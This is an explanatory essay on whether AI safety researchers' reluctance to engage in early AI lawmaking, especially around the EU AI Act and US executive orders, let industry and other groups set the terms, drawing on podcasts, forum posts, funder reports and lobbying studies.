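# Whether AI safety researchers' absence from early AI policy let others set its terms

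## What is the claim that safety researchers left early AI policy to others?

AI safety here means the effort to keep very capable AI systems from causing catastrophes, including human extinction. It began among a small number of researchers, donors and non-profits. Most of them were thinking about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which did not yet exist. AGI means AI that could match people at almost any intellectual task. Governments started to pay attention to AI around 2016. For the next six years, many safety researchers kept their distance from lawmaking, partly because they feared that premature rules would be bad.

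The counterargument to holding back is that governments were going to write AI rules anyway, so those who stayed out let others set the terms. Nicolas Moës and Jared Brown made this case in a Future of Life Institute (FLI) podcast, *On the Long-term Importance of Current AI Policy* (2020), released one day before the European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020). Moës was the Brussels representative of The Future Society, a think tank, and Brown handled US government affairs for FLI, a non-profit that works on extinction risks. Moës said that officials were already writing AI policy and that the first law would be "quite sticky". Brown added that governments return to a subject perhaps once in five or ten years, so anyone who brought a brilliant idea three years later would probably be too late.

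*What is the EU AI Act and why should you care about it?* (2021) made the same case on the forum of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good by quantitative reasoning and that supplied much of AI safety's early money and talent. The post conceded that the movement had good reason to hesitate over policy, since hardly anyone knew what good AI policy looked like, but said the choice was to engage with the EU's draft law "now or never". *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026), an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, blames the safety community's habit of working behind the scenes for "a vacuum" that industry lobbyists and populist politicians are now filling.

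### The four groups

The safety community consists of the researchers, funders and organisations chiefly concerned with catastrophic or existential risk from advanced AI. Their central fear is losing control of machines that are smarter than people and pursue goals nobody chose. The community includes FLI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), founded in 2000. Many of its members do technical alignment research, which aims to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend.

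Ethics and accountability groups worry about AI systems already in use, and about bias, opacity and the treatment of workers. A good example is the AI Now Institute, then at New York University. Its *AI Now Report 2018* (2018) opens with surveillance, facial recognition and automated decisions by government agencies, then turns to the limits of technical "fixes" for bias. The accompanying announcement, *Let's begin with better regulation* (2018), describes accountability as the core of that year's AI scandals.

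In January 2021 European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil-liberties groups, and 61 other organisations asked the European Commission to ban certain uses of AI. EDRi's *Civil society calls for AI red lines* (2021) lists biometric mass surveillance, structural discrimination and obstacles to a fair hearing among the signatories' fears. EPIC, an American privacy organisation that signed the request, highlights AI at the border, social scoring and predictive policing in *Civil Society Groups Urge EU to Prohibit Certain Red-Line Uses of AI* (2021).

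Industry groups feared cost and uncertainty. Bitkom (2020), the German digital trade association, saw no need in principle for AI-specific regulation across Europe. DIGITALEUROPE (2020), a European trade body with a seat on the Commission's expert group on AI, was more accommodating and proposed its own "balanced" framework. Razis (2020), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, asked Europe for a stable regulatory environment and strongly endorsed the White House's draft guidance on regulating AI.

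These groups overlap. AI Now signed the EDRi letter. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which brought extinction risk to a wide readership, helped motivate the founding of OpenAI, according to Transformer, so some of the industry grew out of the same worries as the safety community. Critics were also not always split into two hostile camps. In 2023, *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* still described the identity-based conflict between people worried about present harms and people worried about future ones as "nascent". Transformer's *The "ethics vs safety" fight misses the real enemy* treats the quarrel as a distraction from the technology companies' much better funded campaign against regulation.

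### How a framing leads to a rule

Framing a technology, such as a GPT-4-generation chatbot from 2023, means choosing what counts as the problem, who is responsible for it and which remedies people consider.

Someone who regards an AI system as a consumer product will worry that it misleads customers, hold the seller responsible, and consider a label a sufficient remedy. The EU's 2021 draft AI Act included this remedy. *What is the EU AI Act and why should you care about it?* explains that the draft would make it illegal for a customer-service chatbot to pose as a human agent.

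Someone who sees the same chatbot as a source of discrimination will look at its training data, the people who labelled that data and the firms that deploy the chatbot. This is the view in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, a research institute founded by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru. *Stochastic Parrots* is a well-known paper on the dangers of large language models. The statement calls for rules on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

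A third person sees a step towards systems that nobody can control. FLI's open letter of March 2023, which drew more than 30,000 signatures, took this view. The Conversation's *Let's base AI debates on reality, not extreme fears about the future* quotes its description of a race to build digital minds that no one can "understand, predict, or reliably control". FLI called for a pause of at least six months in training anything more powerful than GPT-4, which puts the burden on the developer before there is any product to label or audit. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote *Stochastic Parrots*, objected to the framing. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, she says the letter asserted "a set of priorities and a narrative on AI" that suited FLI's supporters.

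None of these rules can substitute for another. A chatbot that discloses it is a machine can still be biased, and one that isn't biased can still be a step towards something dangerous. A legislature that has based its law on one framing will have to write new definitions, and probably regulate a different set of companies, before the law can work for another framing.

### Three terms from the study of policy

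A policy window is a limited period in which officials are ready to act on an issue. Moës thought one had opened by 2020 because AI was now in so many products and the effects of Facebook's algorithms had panicked the public and politicians.

Path dependence is the tendency of early rules and institutions to limit what lawmakers can adopt later. Moës said that officials revising a law almost copy and paste the old passages, so a paragraph on safety could reappear ten years later even if its original backers had lost all influence. Advisers also create path dependence, because those who have spent 10 or 15 years on a subject have an authority that a newcomer cannot quickly acquire. Moës expected those advisers to be people concerned with short-term issues.

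The question is hard to settle because nobody can observe the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened if the safety community had acted differently. Brown gave the example of nuclear weapons, saying that nobody can trace every way their first use changed later policy. The best anyone can do is compare cases, such as provisions that safety advocates worked on early and provisions they reached late.

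### The four premises

Spelled out, the claim has four parts:

1. Governments were going to make rules for AI whatever safety researchers did.
2. Safety researchers stayed out while governments were making them.
3. Had safety researchers taken part, the terms would have been different.
4. The terms lasted, and changing them later was costly.

Safety researchers' absence was a serious mistake only if all four claims are true, or close to true. Any one of them could be false even if the others are true, and each has to be checked against different evidence.

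The premise that AI rules were coming regardless would be weaker if a government had discussed AI for years without passing a general law, as the US Congress appears to have done. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that Congress had enacted no broad regulatory authority over AI. Members had introduced hundreds of bills mentioning AI since 2017, but fewer than 30 had become law by May 2025, nearly half of them provisions in spending or defence legislation. Others could not have set the terms of a law that Congress never passed, though agencies and the White House can also set terms. The premise would also be weaker if some rules existed only because safety advocates had pushed for them.

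Safety researchers were not entirely absent from early AI policy. Moës and Brown were working in Brussels and Washington by early 2020. FLI published a detailed response to the EU's draft law, the *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* (2021), on 4 August 2021, less than four months after the draft appeared. A weaker version of the claim may still be true, since the complaint in the podcast was that very few such people were present, and commenting on a draft gives less influence than helping to decide what goes into it.

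The third premise is the hardest to test. It would be weaker if lawmakers heard safety proposals early and ignored them, or if advocates who arrived late got much the same provisions that early ones would have sought. Moës, who was arguing for more presence, gave some evidence against it, saying that AGI was still "too early" a subject for policy discussions in Brussels and that raising it was not politically feasible. If that was right, twenty more safety advocates could not have put AGI on the agenda. They would have had to ask for something else, such as general requirements on robustness, and hope that it proved useful later.

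Quick and easy reversals would count against the fourth premise, but two recent examples are weaker evidence than they look. President Trump revoked President Biden's main executive order on AI on the first day of a new term, but an executive order is about the least durable rule a US government can make. In 2026 the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems before they had taken effect, but postponing a rule does not change its definitions. The 2021 forum post predicted that the EU's law would last, because the big European laws on data protection and chemicals had seen few major updates. It also expressed doubt that this precedent would hold if AI began to transform society quickly and visibly.

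One case suggests that newcomers could get a hearing despite the authority of long-serving advisers. MIRI (2024) reports that its chief executive took part in a US Senate forum on AI in 2023, the year the institute first made policy a priority. The Senate majority leader opened the session by asking those present how likely they thought an AI doomsday was.

If early terms last, as the fourth premise holds, then early mistakes last too, though the premise's supporters do not always mention this. One reader replied to the forum post that setting up institutions soon might lock in features chosen with less understanding than people would have later. This argument for waiting rests on the same belief about path dependence as the argument for getting involved early.

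### Three kinds of absence

"Stayed out" can describe at least three different things, and people who make the claim often run them together.

Some organisations did no policy work. MIRI says it had mostly spent its time on alignment research and outreach to technical audiences. Until 2023 it was much more hopeful about a technical solution than about an international agreement to halt development, which it thought would obviously be difficult to enact and enforce.

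Others did research on governance without advocating anything in particular. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, first drafted at Oxford in 2016, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) listed desirable properties for policy in a world approaching superintelligence, such as more effort on safety and a lower risk of catastrophic failures of global coordination. They said that concrete policy options "will require further work". An official who agreed with the whole paper would still have had no specific provisions to put in a bill. The field is still debating this division between research and advocacy. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 post by the head of a think tank, argues that governance work should be judged by whether it changes people's minds. It cites a survey from that February in which AI safety leaders ranked advocacy, policy and governance as their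 top priorities.

Some people took part without mentioning catastrophic risk. Moës himself did this in Brussels for tactical reasons. Policymakers might dismiss someone who talked only about AGI as irrelevant, and that person would then miss the chance to gain experience and standing. A search of the public record for the word "extinction" would miss such participants, but a count of safety-minded people at meetings would include them.

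Whether researchers were absent or present but silent matters for the claim's premises. MIRI could have ended its absence by hiring policy staff, and the Oxford researchers could have ended theirs by drafting clauses. Greater involvement would not have helped someone who was already taking part in policy discussions but keeping quiet. It is unclear whether speaking up would have changed the text or only lost them their place in those discussions.

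### Main steps in the EU and the US, 2016 to 2026

Most of the European dates below come from the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, and the 2019 entry comes from the research portal openresearch.amsterdam. The sources for the US executive orders from 2019 to January 2025 are AI Law Wiki's *United States Federal Authorities* and Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*.

- 2016, EU: The European Parliament works on a non-binding report about robots and civil law.
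- October 2016, US: The Obama administration publishes *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*.
- 25 April 2018, EU: The European Commission publishes its strategy, "Artificial Intelligence for Europe".
- 13 August 2018, US: A defence act creates the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence.
- 11 February 2019, US: President Trump signs Executive Order 13859 on American leadership in AI.
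- April 2019, EU: The Commission's High-Level Expert Group presents its ethics guidelines.
- 19 February 2020, EU: The European Commission publishes its White Paper on AI.
- January 2021, US: The National AI Initiative Act becomes law.
- March 2021, US: The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence delivers its final report.
- 21 April 2021, EU: The Commission proposes the AI Act.
- 4 October 2022, US: The White House unveils its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights.
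- 6 December 2022, EU: The Council agrees its position on the AI Act.
- January 2023, US: The National Institute of Standards and Technology releases its AI Risk Management Framework.
- July 2023, US: Seven AI companies make voluntary safety commitments to the White House.
- 30 October 2023, US: President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on safe, secure and trustworthy AI.
- 9 December 2023, EU: The Council and the Parliament reach a provisional deal on the AI Act.
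- 21 May 2024, EU: The Council gives the AI Act its final approval.
- 1 August 2024, EU: The AI Act enters into force.
- 20 January 2025, US: President Trump revokes Executive Order 14110.
- 23 January 2025, US: President Trump signs Executive Order 14179 on removing barriers to AI leadership.
- September 2025, US: California enacts the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act.
- 11 December 2025, US: President Trump signs Executive Order 14365 against conflicting state AI laws.
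- 19 December 2025, US: New York enacts the RAISE Act.
- June 2026, US: President Trump signs Executive Order 14409, which covers frontier models.
- 29 June 2026, EU: The Council approves changes to the AI Act, including later dates for high-risk systems.
- 2 August 2026, EU: Most of the AI Act's rules take effect.

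## Why did many safety researchers hold back, and who disagreed at the time?

Safety researchers and funders who held back mostly thought that early rules would do harm, or that nobody yet knew which rules to ask for. Staff at Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, put both views in writing. In 2016 they knew of only one other private funder on a similar scale in the field, Elon Musk, so their doubts affected where the money went.

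### The fear of premature rules

In May 2016 Holden Karnofsky announced in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that Open Philanthropy would make AI a major priority that year. Karnofsky saw at least a 10% chance that within 20 years AI would change the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution had. But the AI of 2016 seemed to pose few risks and do a lot of good, so Karnofsky thought that regulating it would probably be unhelpful or even counterproductive. Rules might slow useful products, or drive research underground or abroad.

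Karnofsky also worried that if Open Philanthropy paid people to think and talk about the misuse of AI, they would have an incentive to attract as much attention as possible, and that this attention would make bad rules more likely. Funders who believe this will be wary of policy advocates even when they like the advocates' proposals.

Karnofsky also feared that talk of catastrophe would make AI researchers, many of whom opposed regulation, hostile to discussing risk at all. That would have been a problem because Open Philanthropy wanted leading researchers to do the technical safety work. The evidence for this fear was thin. Open Philanthropy had asked 35 researchers for a conversation and spoken to 25, and had met fewer strong sceptics than it expected. But a few prominent people whom it suspected of scepticism declined to talk, and researchers who were polite about a funder's research plans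 might still have opposed a law.

Karnofsky was nonetheless interested in funding institutions that would analyse in public whether and when governments should step in, even if they only argued against regulation for the foreseeable future. The same post calls premature regulation "already a live risk", because AI had received so much attention, some of it exaggerated. These views are hard to reconcile with staying out of policy. If bad rules were a real possibility anyway, silence would do little to stop them, and an institution that argued against them would at least have got to know the officials.

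Karnofsky had another reason to think waiting would do little harm. He expected that if transformative AI came very close, many people would be intensely aware of the risks and work on reducing them. That may well be true, but by then others could already have written the law.

### Not knowing what to ask for

Carrick Flynn, who managed the AI strategy programme at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave the fullest version of the argument from ignorance in *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* (2017), writing in a personal capacity. Flynn thought most concrete policy work would have to wait until researchers had sorted out some very large and badly defined questions, such as how AI would develop and how to avoid an arms race. Flynn called this "disentanglement research" and thought very few people were good at it.

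Flynn listed policy questions that nobody could yet answer: whether governments should loosen or tighten intellectual property law for machine learning, whether they should set up a national AI lab, and whether companies should be strictly liable for AI accidents, meaning they pay for the damage even if they were not careless. Flynn reported a wide consensus against proposing concrete policies before the answers were clearer. Only three requests to governments seemed safe: fund safety research, commit to using AI for the common good, and avoid arms races. A tentative fourth was to fund international research projects in neutral countries.

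The community was too unsure of its basic policy goals to draft legislation. Flynn had heard thoughtful people argue, tentatively, that government regulation and antitrust law might be bad for the long-term future, and that invasive surveillance and weaker cybersecurity might be good for it.

Flynn also cited path dependence as a reason to wait. It is hard to pass the exact opposite of a law you recently lobbied for, so a mistaken early request could do lasting damage. Meanwhile, Flynn argued, people should build skills and get into positions of influence, especially in the US federal government, so that they could move quickly once researchers had found a direction.

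The community was recruiting for policy work at the time. In June 2017 the careers organisation 80,000 Hours launched its podcast with an episode by Wiblin (2017), *Miles Brundage on the world's desperate need for AI strategists*, and it had just published a guide to careers in the field. But the career profile *Long-term AI policy strategy research and implementation* advises newcomers to spend their first few years learning about the issues and meeting people rather than pushing a specific proposal. It cites the unilateralist's curse, the problem that when many people can each take a risky step alone, the most overconfident of them decides whether it happens.

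Some of the absence from policy in these years probably came from a shortage of suitable people rather than from any theory about premature rules. Daniel Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's AI programme, discussed its plans in a talk, *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (Dewey, 2017). He said that technical alignment already had professors and PhD students to fund, whereas AI strategy needed people who understood geopolitics, technology policy and machine learning, and no academic field trained them. He admitted that Open Philanthropy was "not really sure how to build this field". Its staff were talking to government groups and think tanks, but he described the work as scattered and experimental.

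### Uncertainty about good and harm

In 2020, Luke Muehlhauser's *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* described Open Philanthropy's difficulty as "sign uncertainty", meaning that it didn't know whether reaching a goal would help or hurt. One example was tighter regulation in the US and Europe, which legislators were then considering. Such regulation might reduce catastrophic risk, or increase it by giving an advantage to countries with lower safety standards.

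An example from Muehlhauser shows why this mattered so much to a grantmaker. He imagined a $1 million grant with a 60% chance of doing nothing and a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit. Its expected value is 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, or one unit for every $25,000. If half of the 60% is really a chance of doing 100 units of harm, the expected value falls to (0.4 × 100) − (0.3 × 100) = 10 units, or one for every $100,000. The grant is still worth making in principle, but each expected unit of benefit costs four times as much, and a funder comparing it with technical research or malaria nets may well turn it down.

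Open Philanthropy, the safety community's largest funder, did fund governance work. It paid for research at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and for scholarships and career advice. Although it was still unsure what it wanted American officials to do, it also paid to educate them, funding training and advice to governments through the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in Washington and the Wilson Center, which ran AI seminars for congressional staff.

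Muehlhauser opened with a hopeful precedent. As the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, two foundations funded a task force on its nuclear arsenal. The task force presented its report to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar and helped to draft a bill later that year. By 2013 the resulting programme had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads. Muehlhauser used the story only to show that technology governance can achieve a lot, but it also fits the plan of preparing experts for the day they are needed. Those experts, however, already knew that they wanted money and expertise to secure the weapons. In 2020 Open Philanthropy could pay for seminars but could not have told the audience what to put in a bill.

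Waiting does not seem to have produced agreement. In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, Muehlhauser (2021) reported hundreds of hours of discussion with veterans of the field. They still had very little consensus on which goals were worth pursuing, or even on whether faster or slower AI progress would be safer, and possibly less than a few years earlier. Limited strategic clarity still seemed to be a key bottleneck in late 2022, so MichaelA and MaxRa sent a survey to 229 knowledgeable people, 107 of whom replied (*Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, 2023).

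That counts against Flynn's plan, because five years after the 2017 post, the research that was supposed to come first had not finished, and the EU was well into negotiating its law. Acting in ignorance would not necessarily have been better. If nobody could tell good rules from bad ones in 2022, people lobbying in 2017 could easily have asked for bad ones. But waiting until researchers knew enough had turned into waiting with no end date, which supporters of the plan would probably not have chosen openly. Flynn's post now carries a note saying that it is no longer endorsed.

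### Early dissent

Within days of Flynn's post, a reader who described having an inside view of Washington objected that delay could do as much harm as a mediocre recommendation, because other groups would push their own policies in the meantime and become known as the people to consult. The reader had seen Washington think tanks start to hire for AI work and expected the subject to become crowded. The reader wrote that inaction by AI strategists would mean "the implementation of less considered policy".

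This reader also drew the opposite conclusion from Flynn's point about mistakes, arguing that reversible ones are best made early, when they do little harm and people can learn from them. The reader added that somebody would have to introduce officials to AI, and that it would be better if they first heard about it as a safety problem than as a source of military advantage. The reader asked only that the community consider how much uncertainty it was willing to accept, and did not call for immediate action.

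Another reply criticised disentanglement research itself. The commenter thought that if ten clever outsiders theorised about the medical profession, they would come up with nonsense that anyone with years of experience in it could refute in minutes. Governments are also complicated, so working inside them on less important matters might teach more than thinking about them from Oxford. If this is right, holding back from policy helped to cause the ignorance that people gave as their reason for doing so.

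Something similar came up in the comments on Muehlhauser's 2021 post, where a commenter with experience of long-term government planning had asked several safety organisations about policy research and was repeatedly told it was someone else's job. The commenter had found useful goals fairly easy to identify, such as clear lines of responsibility when armed forces buy AI. Muehlhauser replied that people had done a fair amount of such work in private, and that it usually failed to convince anyone who did not already agree with it. There was no consensus even on making governments generally better informed about AI, Muehlhauser added, though some objectors thought this unimportant rather than harmful.

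### The case for entering in 2020

Moës and Brown made the opposing case at greater length in the Future of Life Institute podcast of February 2020. Moës said officials had gaps to fill and would ask anyone who knew about AI to join an expert group or send a position paper. Brown pointed out that governments and companies had already issued some 80 sets of AI principles and were now turning principles into binding law. The EU planned to legislate within the Commission's five-year term. Moës thought this left very little time, since it takes years to understand the issues and get to know the people who decide them.

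The next step in the argument was that the first legislation to pass would "probably shape the box in which future legislation can evolve". Later lawmakers could make changes within those limits but would struggle to go beyond them. If safety advocates got words about robustness or value alignment into a first law, officials would probably copy them into later ones. Brown suggested aiming for "evergreen" rules, worded generally enough to stay useful as AI became more powerful.

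Another argument was that newcomers would lack the authority of long-serving advisers. Moës said the players in Brussels were already in place, knew one another, and were bargaining among themselves rather than listening to outsiders. Brown thought that many of the players were in place, but not all, and that the most powerful was industry, which had noticed that governments wanted to regulate.

Of these steps, the one about copying is the most useful to a small group, because a single good paragraph could outlast its writers. The one about the board is the weakest. Moës ended the podcast by asking interested listeners to get in touch, but if Brussels was already closed to outsiders in February 2020, it was late to be recruiting them. Both speakers worked in policy and wanted more colleagues, and they argued from their own experience rather than from research on lobbying.

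Brown also gave an example that weakens the claim about closing windows. Governments decide how much to spend on AI safety research in every annual budget. Funding for this research was first on Flynn's short list of safe requests, so the safety community could have asked for it every year without waiting for a big law or better theories.

Moës conceded that it was too early to raise AGI in Brussels. Moës knew a couple of policymakers who would be keen to discuss it, but most saw AI as more of an opportunity than a risk, so a pessimistic story would go down badly. Karnofsky had feared in 2016 that alarming people would backfire, and Moës broadly agreed four years later. They disagreed about whether safety researchers should take part in policy discussions anyway, on other topics.

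### Four predictions

The podcast was recorded before the EU drafted its AI law and before chatbots made AI a mass-market product, so its claims can be treated as predictions. The timescales below are the speakers' own where they gave them.

| Prediction in February 2020 | Timescale | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| First laws are hard to change | None given | Lawmakers soon rewrite the main definitions or duties |
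| Safety wording, once in, is copied forward | 10 to 15 years, so 2030 to 2035 | A later text drops the wording or empties it of meaning |
| Latecomers lack access and arrive after the decisions | About three years, so early 2023 | People new to policy in 2023 get a hearing and win provisions |
| Windows reopen only every five to ten years | 2025 to 2030, counting from the podcast | A government that has just legislated takes up major AI rules again within five years |

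It is too early to judge fully whether safety wording gets copied from one text to the next, because nobody will know until the 2030s what a thorough revision of the EU's law keeps. A partial test is whether safety language in the early European documents survived into the draft and then into the final text.

The prediction about windows depends on the starting date. Brown seems to have meant the years after a government passes its formative law on a subject. The EU passed its law in 2024, so a major new EU law before 2029 would count against the prediction. The US Congress has passed no such law, so the prediction barely applies there. It may also hold only in calm periods. If panic over Facebook helped open the 2020 window, a bigger shock could presumably open another one early.

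### Did Brussels matter?

People who agreed that policy work was worthwhile still disagreed about where to do it. On the Effective Altruism Forum, they argued over whether EU rules would affect anyone outside Europe. The hope was for a "Brussels effect", in which foreign companies follow EU rules even where they don't have to, or foreign governments copy them. Without it, a good European law might have no effect on a dangerous system built in California.

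MichaelA's *Collection of work on 'Should you focus on the EU'* (2022) lists 14 pieces on the question. It is a quick list and surely misses some, but only three date from before 2021, the year the Commission published its draft, and nine are from 2022. One of the nine is a supplement to Siegmann and Anderljung's report *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which came out 16 months after the draft. These dates are awkward for the safety community if Moës was right about first texts, because much of the community was still discussing whether to go to Brussels after the first text had appeared.

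On 31 January 2022, a forum writer using the name Nicolas set out the arguments on each side in *Should you work in the European Union to do AGI governance?* Nicolas believed on balance that the EU mattered but tried to make the opposing arguments as strong as possible. One argument for working there was that legal definitions of words such as "accuracy" and "robustness" could shape how industry handled them for 15 to 30 years. Another was that people present when officials made decisions would gain experience and contacts.

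However, only 10 of 74 known AGI projects were in the EU, and the EU had almost no military research. European rules might also slow American companies more than Chinese ones, because the Americans earned more of their revenue in Europe. If AGI arrived within about five years, the law would come too late to change how companies worked, and if it took more than 40, the effects of early choices would have faded. MathiasKB (2022) argued in *EU's importance for AI governance is conditional on AI trajectories* that the Brussels effect would be strong on some paths of AI development and weak on others. MathiasKB had urged people in a 2021 forum post to engage with the draft "now or never", so even an advocate of engagement saw it as something of a gamble.

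Nicolas also set out the argument that policy work could make AGI less safe. Explaining AGI to officials might persuade them to race for it, and making safety a political issue might lead companies to fund misleading research, as happened with tobacco and climate change. These worries are more specific than Karnofsky's, but they apply mainly to people who talk to officials about AGI, and much less to someone helping to define "robustness" in a product law.

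In the comments on *Should you work in the European Union to do AGI governance?*, Richard doubted that the EU could act quickly and decisively in a crisis over AGI, and thought raw national power would matter more by then. Nicolas accepted the point about speed, but replied that a regulator with 20 years' practice in auditing AI would be worth having before the crisis came. Nicolas considered the lack of effective altruist time and money in the EU "an unfortunate mistake".

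The same writer, Nicolas, thought the most likely bad outcome was a law that did nothing. In *Will the EU regulations on AI matter*, also from 2022, he compared such a law to the cookie banners that Europeans click away on websites. Developers might tick a box to confirm that their algorithm shares humanity's values. Politicians could then call the law a success, and demand for further rules might disappear for 20 years. Nicolas thought this could easily happen because few of the people involved had a reason to care whether the law worked. Civil-society groups followed their donors' concerns, companies wanted lower costs, and policymakers wanted to improve their political position.

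This gives the safety community a reason to take part even without a grand strategy, since spotting an empty requirement takes much less foresight than designing a good one. But it would have needed people to do this, and Nicolas estimated that the effective altruists working on EU AI governance at the start of 2022 were equivalent to about five full-time staff. The post argued from that figure both that one more person could make a big difference and that there was hardly a profession to join.

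## Does arriving first in a policy debate bring lasting influence?

In 2020, Moës and Brown argued from their own experience that the first people into a debate shape the laws that follow. Political scientists have tested part of this idea on subjects other than AI. They call the extra influence a group gains by taking part before others a first-mover advantage. Few researchers have measured it in lobbying, and the most direct evidence comes from the Covid-19 pandemic.

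### Early lobbying in the pandemic

Crepaz, Hanegraaff and Junk (2023), in *Is there a first mover advantage in lobbying?*, used survey answers from interest groups in ten European democracies about when they had lobbied on Covid-19 policy. They expected an early start to help mainly groups with plenty of resources and groups that the policy hit hard. Timing was an important predictor of influence, but groups that a new policy hardly affected could not benefit from an early start in the same way. The advantage also varied with the number of staff a group had.

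The pandemic suited such a study because every group faced a new subject at the same time. In most fields nobody can say exactly when a debate began, so it is hard to tell who was early.

The survey project behind the article also produced a book, *Viral Lobbying* (2022). Crepaz, Junk and colleagues surveyed groups in seven countries and at EU level, aiming for similar numbers of business associations, professional associations, trade unions, cause groups and large firms in each place. In June 2020 they wrote to 5,945 organisations, and 22.7% completed the questionnaire. A second round a year later had a response rate of 14.3%.

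Respondents gave the month and week when they first did political work aimed at coronavirus policy. About three quarters had done such work by the end of May 2020. Of these, 19% had started in the first week of March, before the World Health Organisation declared a pandemic, and 22% had started in April or later. Respondents also rated their own impact on political decisions from 0 to 10. The average was 3.7, and roughly half chose 3 or lower.

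The figures below are the researchers' estimates for groups that differ in one respect and are otherwise average. They do not measure the advantage of arriving first, because the book's chapters on mobilisation and influence treat early starts and impact as separate outcomes. "Few staff" means less than one full-time person working on public affairs, and "many staff" means five or more.

| Estimate | Least affected | Most affected | Few staff | Many staff |
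|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbied on Covid-19 policy at all | 56% | 94% | 66% | 93% |
| Started in the first week of March, among those that lobbied | 7% | 25% | 12% | 20% |
| Times lobbied, March to May 2020, among those that lobbied | 11 | 20 | 11 | 22 |
| Own impact, 2020 (0 to 10) | 2.4 | 4.8 | 2.7 | 5.1 |
| Match between policy and the group's goals, 2021 (0 to 10) | no significant difference | no significant difference | 4.3 | 5.8 |

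The kinds of group that tended to start early also tended to think they had made a difference. Starting early may have helped them, or good contacts may explain both. For example, a trade association that gets a call from the ministry in the first week of March will report an early start and, later, some influence, but it might have had the same influence if the ministry had called in April. A survey can't fully separate these explanations, because nobody assigned groups at random to start early or late.

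Self-ratings are also a weak measure of influence. Crepaz and colleagues note that lobbyists tend to overestimate their impact, though apparently to a similar degree across types of group. A different measure also gives a different result. The most affected groups rated their impact twice as high as the least affected groups did, but government policy matched their goals no better than it matched those of the least affected. The book suggests that the benefits of their lobbying spilled over to others. For example, if the travel industry wins a large rescue package, shopkeepers may find it easier to get one too.

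The match between policy and goals is the more relevant measure for someone who cares about what a law says rather than who gets the credit. Staff still made a difference on this measure, and business groups scored 5.1 against 4.4 for NGOs and citizen groups. But the model, which included a group's size, its type and how hard the pandemic had hit it, explained only about 9% of the variation between organisations.

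The pandemic studies support the claim that early groups can get more influence, but they provide little evidence about whether that influence lasts. The second survey went out in the summer of 2021, little more than a year after the first lockdowns, which is too soon to show whether officials will still be copying a group's paragraph ten years later. Governments also relaxed and reimposed restrictions during that time, so a group that influenced the rules in March 2020 could have seen them disappear by July.

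### Who starts a wave of lobbying?

*Timing is everything?* (2013) compares records of the door passes that lobbyists use to enter the European Parliament with the EU's legislative output from 2005 to 2011. It finds that lobbyists' numbers did not rise before bursts of legislation, as would be expected if lobbyists set laws in motion, or afterwards, as would be expected if laws attract lobbyists.

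The result may mean that Brussels had a fairly steady population of lobbyists rather than a new crowd for each law, which would fit Moës's remark that the players were already in place and knew one another. But it does not disprove a first-mover advantage. Door passes do not show which law their holders came to discuss, so one group could have started on a particular subject years before the rest without changing the totals.

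In *Who leads the band?*, Berkhout and Hanegraaff analysed records of lobbyists' meetings with European Commissioners and their senior staff between 2014 and 2024. They used vector autoregression to estimate, for instance, whether meetings with business groups tend to lead to more meetings with NGOs soon afterwards. The method predicts each series of events from its own past and the past of the others.

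In Brussels, business lobbying prompted more business lobbying, while NGOs followed only sometimes and rarely led a sequence of meetings. This counts against a common theory of political strategy, in which the weaker side gains by drawing more people into a dispute. Berkhout and Hanegraaff argue that the people drawn in are mostly other well-organised insiders, so business becomes more dominant as an issue attracts more attention.

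The pandemic survey supports the same conclusion. Crepaz and colleagues estimated that, among groups that lobbied at all, business groups had an 18% chance of starting in the first week of March and a 13% chance of starting in April or later. For NGOs and citizen groups, the chances were 10% and 24%.

This pattern supports only limited conclusions, for two reasons. First, NGOs may rarely go first because they lack the staff, in which case the pattern doesn't show what would happen if they tried. Second, a group can go first and still lose. A 2015 study by Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall, which Crepaz and colleagues review, found that business was more likely to lose in EU policymaking. A company that rushes to a Commissioner may be trying to stop a proposal that is already going against it.

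The American evidence concerns scheduled opportunities to influence policy. *The Timing, Intensity, and Composition of Interest Group Lobbying* (de Figueiredo, 2004) uses data on lobbying spending in US states over periods of up to 25 years. Spending rose sharply while legislatures were writing their budgets, mainly because of business groups. Even groups with little at stake in the budget lobbied harder then, which is consistent with attempts to add riders, provisions on other subjects attached to a budget bill.

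Such windows reopen with every budget, as Brown pointed out about funding for safety research. That weakens the case for urgency, at least in the US, where Congress has passed much of its AI law in spending and defence bills. But the lobbying figures come from states rather than Congress, and they measure effort rather than success. They also suggest that a small group trying to influence a budget would face many business lobbyists.

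### Long stability and sudden change

The podcast's case for entering early rested on path dependence, which is a plausible mechanism. Once companies have built compliance departments around a definition and regulators have trained people to apply it, changing it costs money and frustrates those who have just learned it.

Other scholars put more weight on sudden change. Crepaz and colleagues cite the political scientists Baumgartner and Jones for the view that policy fields are stable most of the time, and treat the pandemic as a break from that stability. They also use the political scientist John Kingdon's idea of a focusing event, a crisis or disaster that directs officials' attention to a problem and can open a window for new policy. Within weeks of the first outbreaks, European governments were closing schools, restricting travel and paying people who could not work.

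The two views agree that old rules mostly stay in place during quiet periods. They differ about what happens after a shock, which matters a great deal for a law written shortly before a jump in technology.

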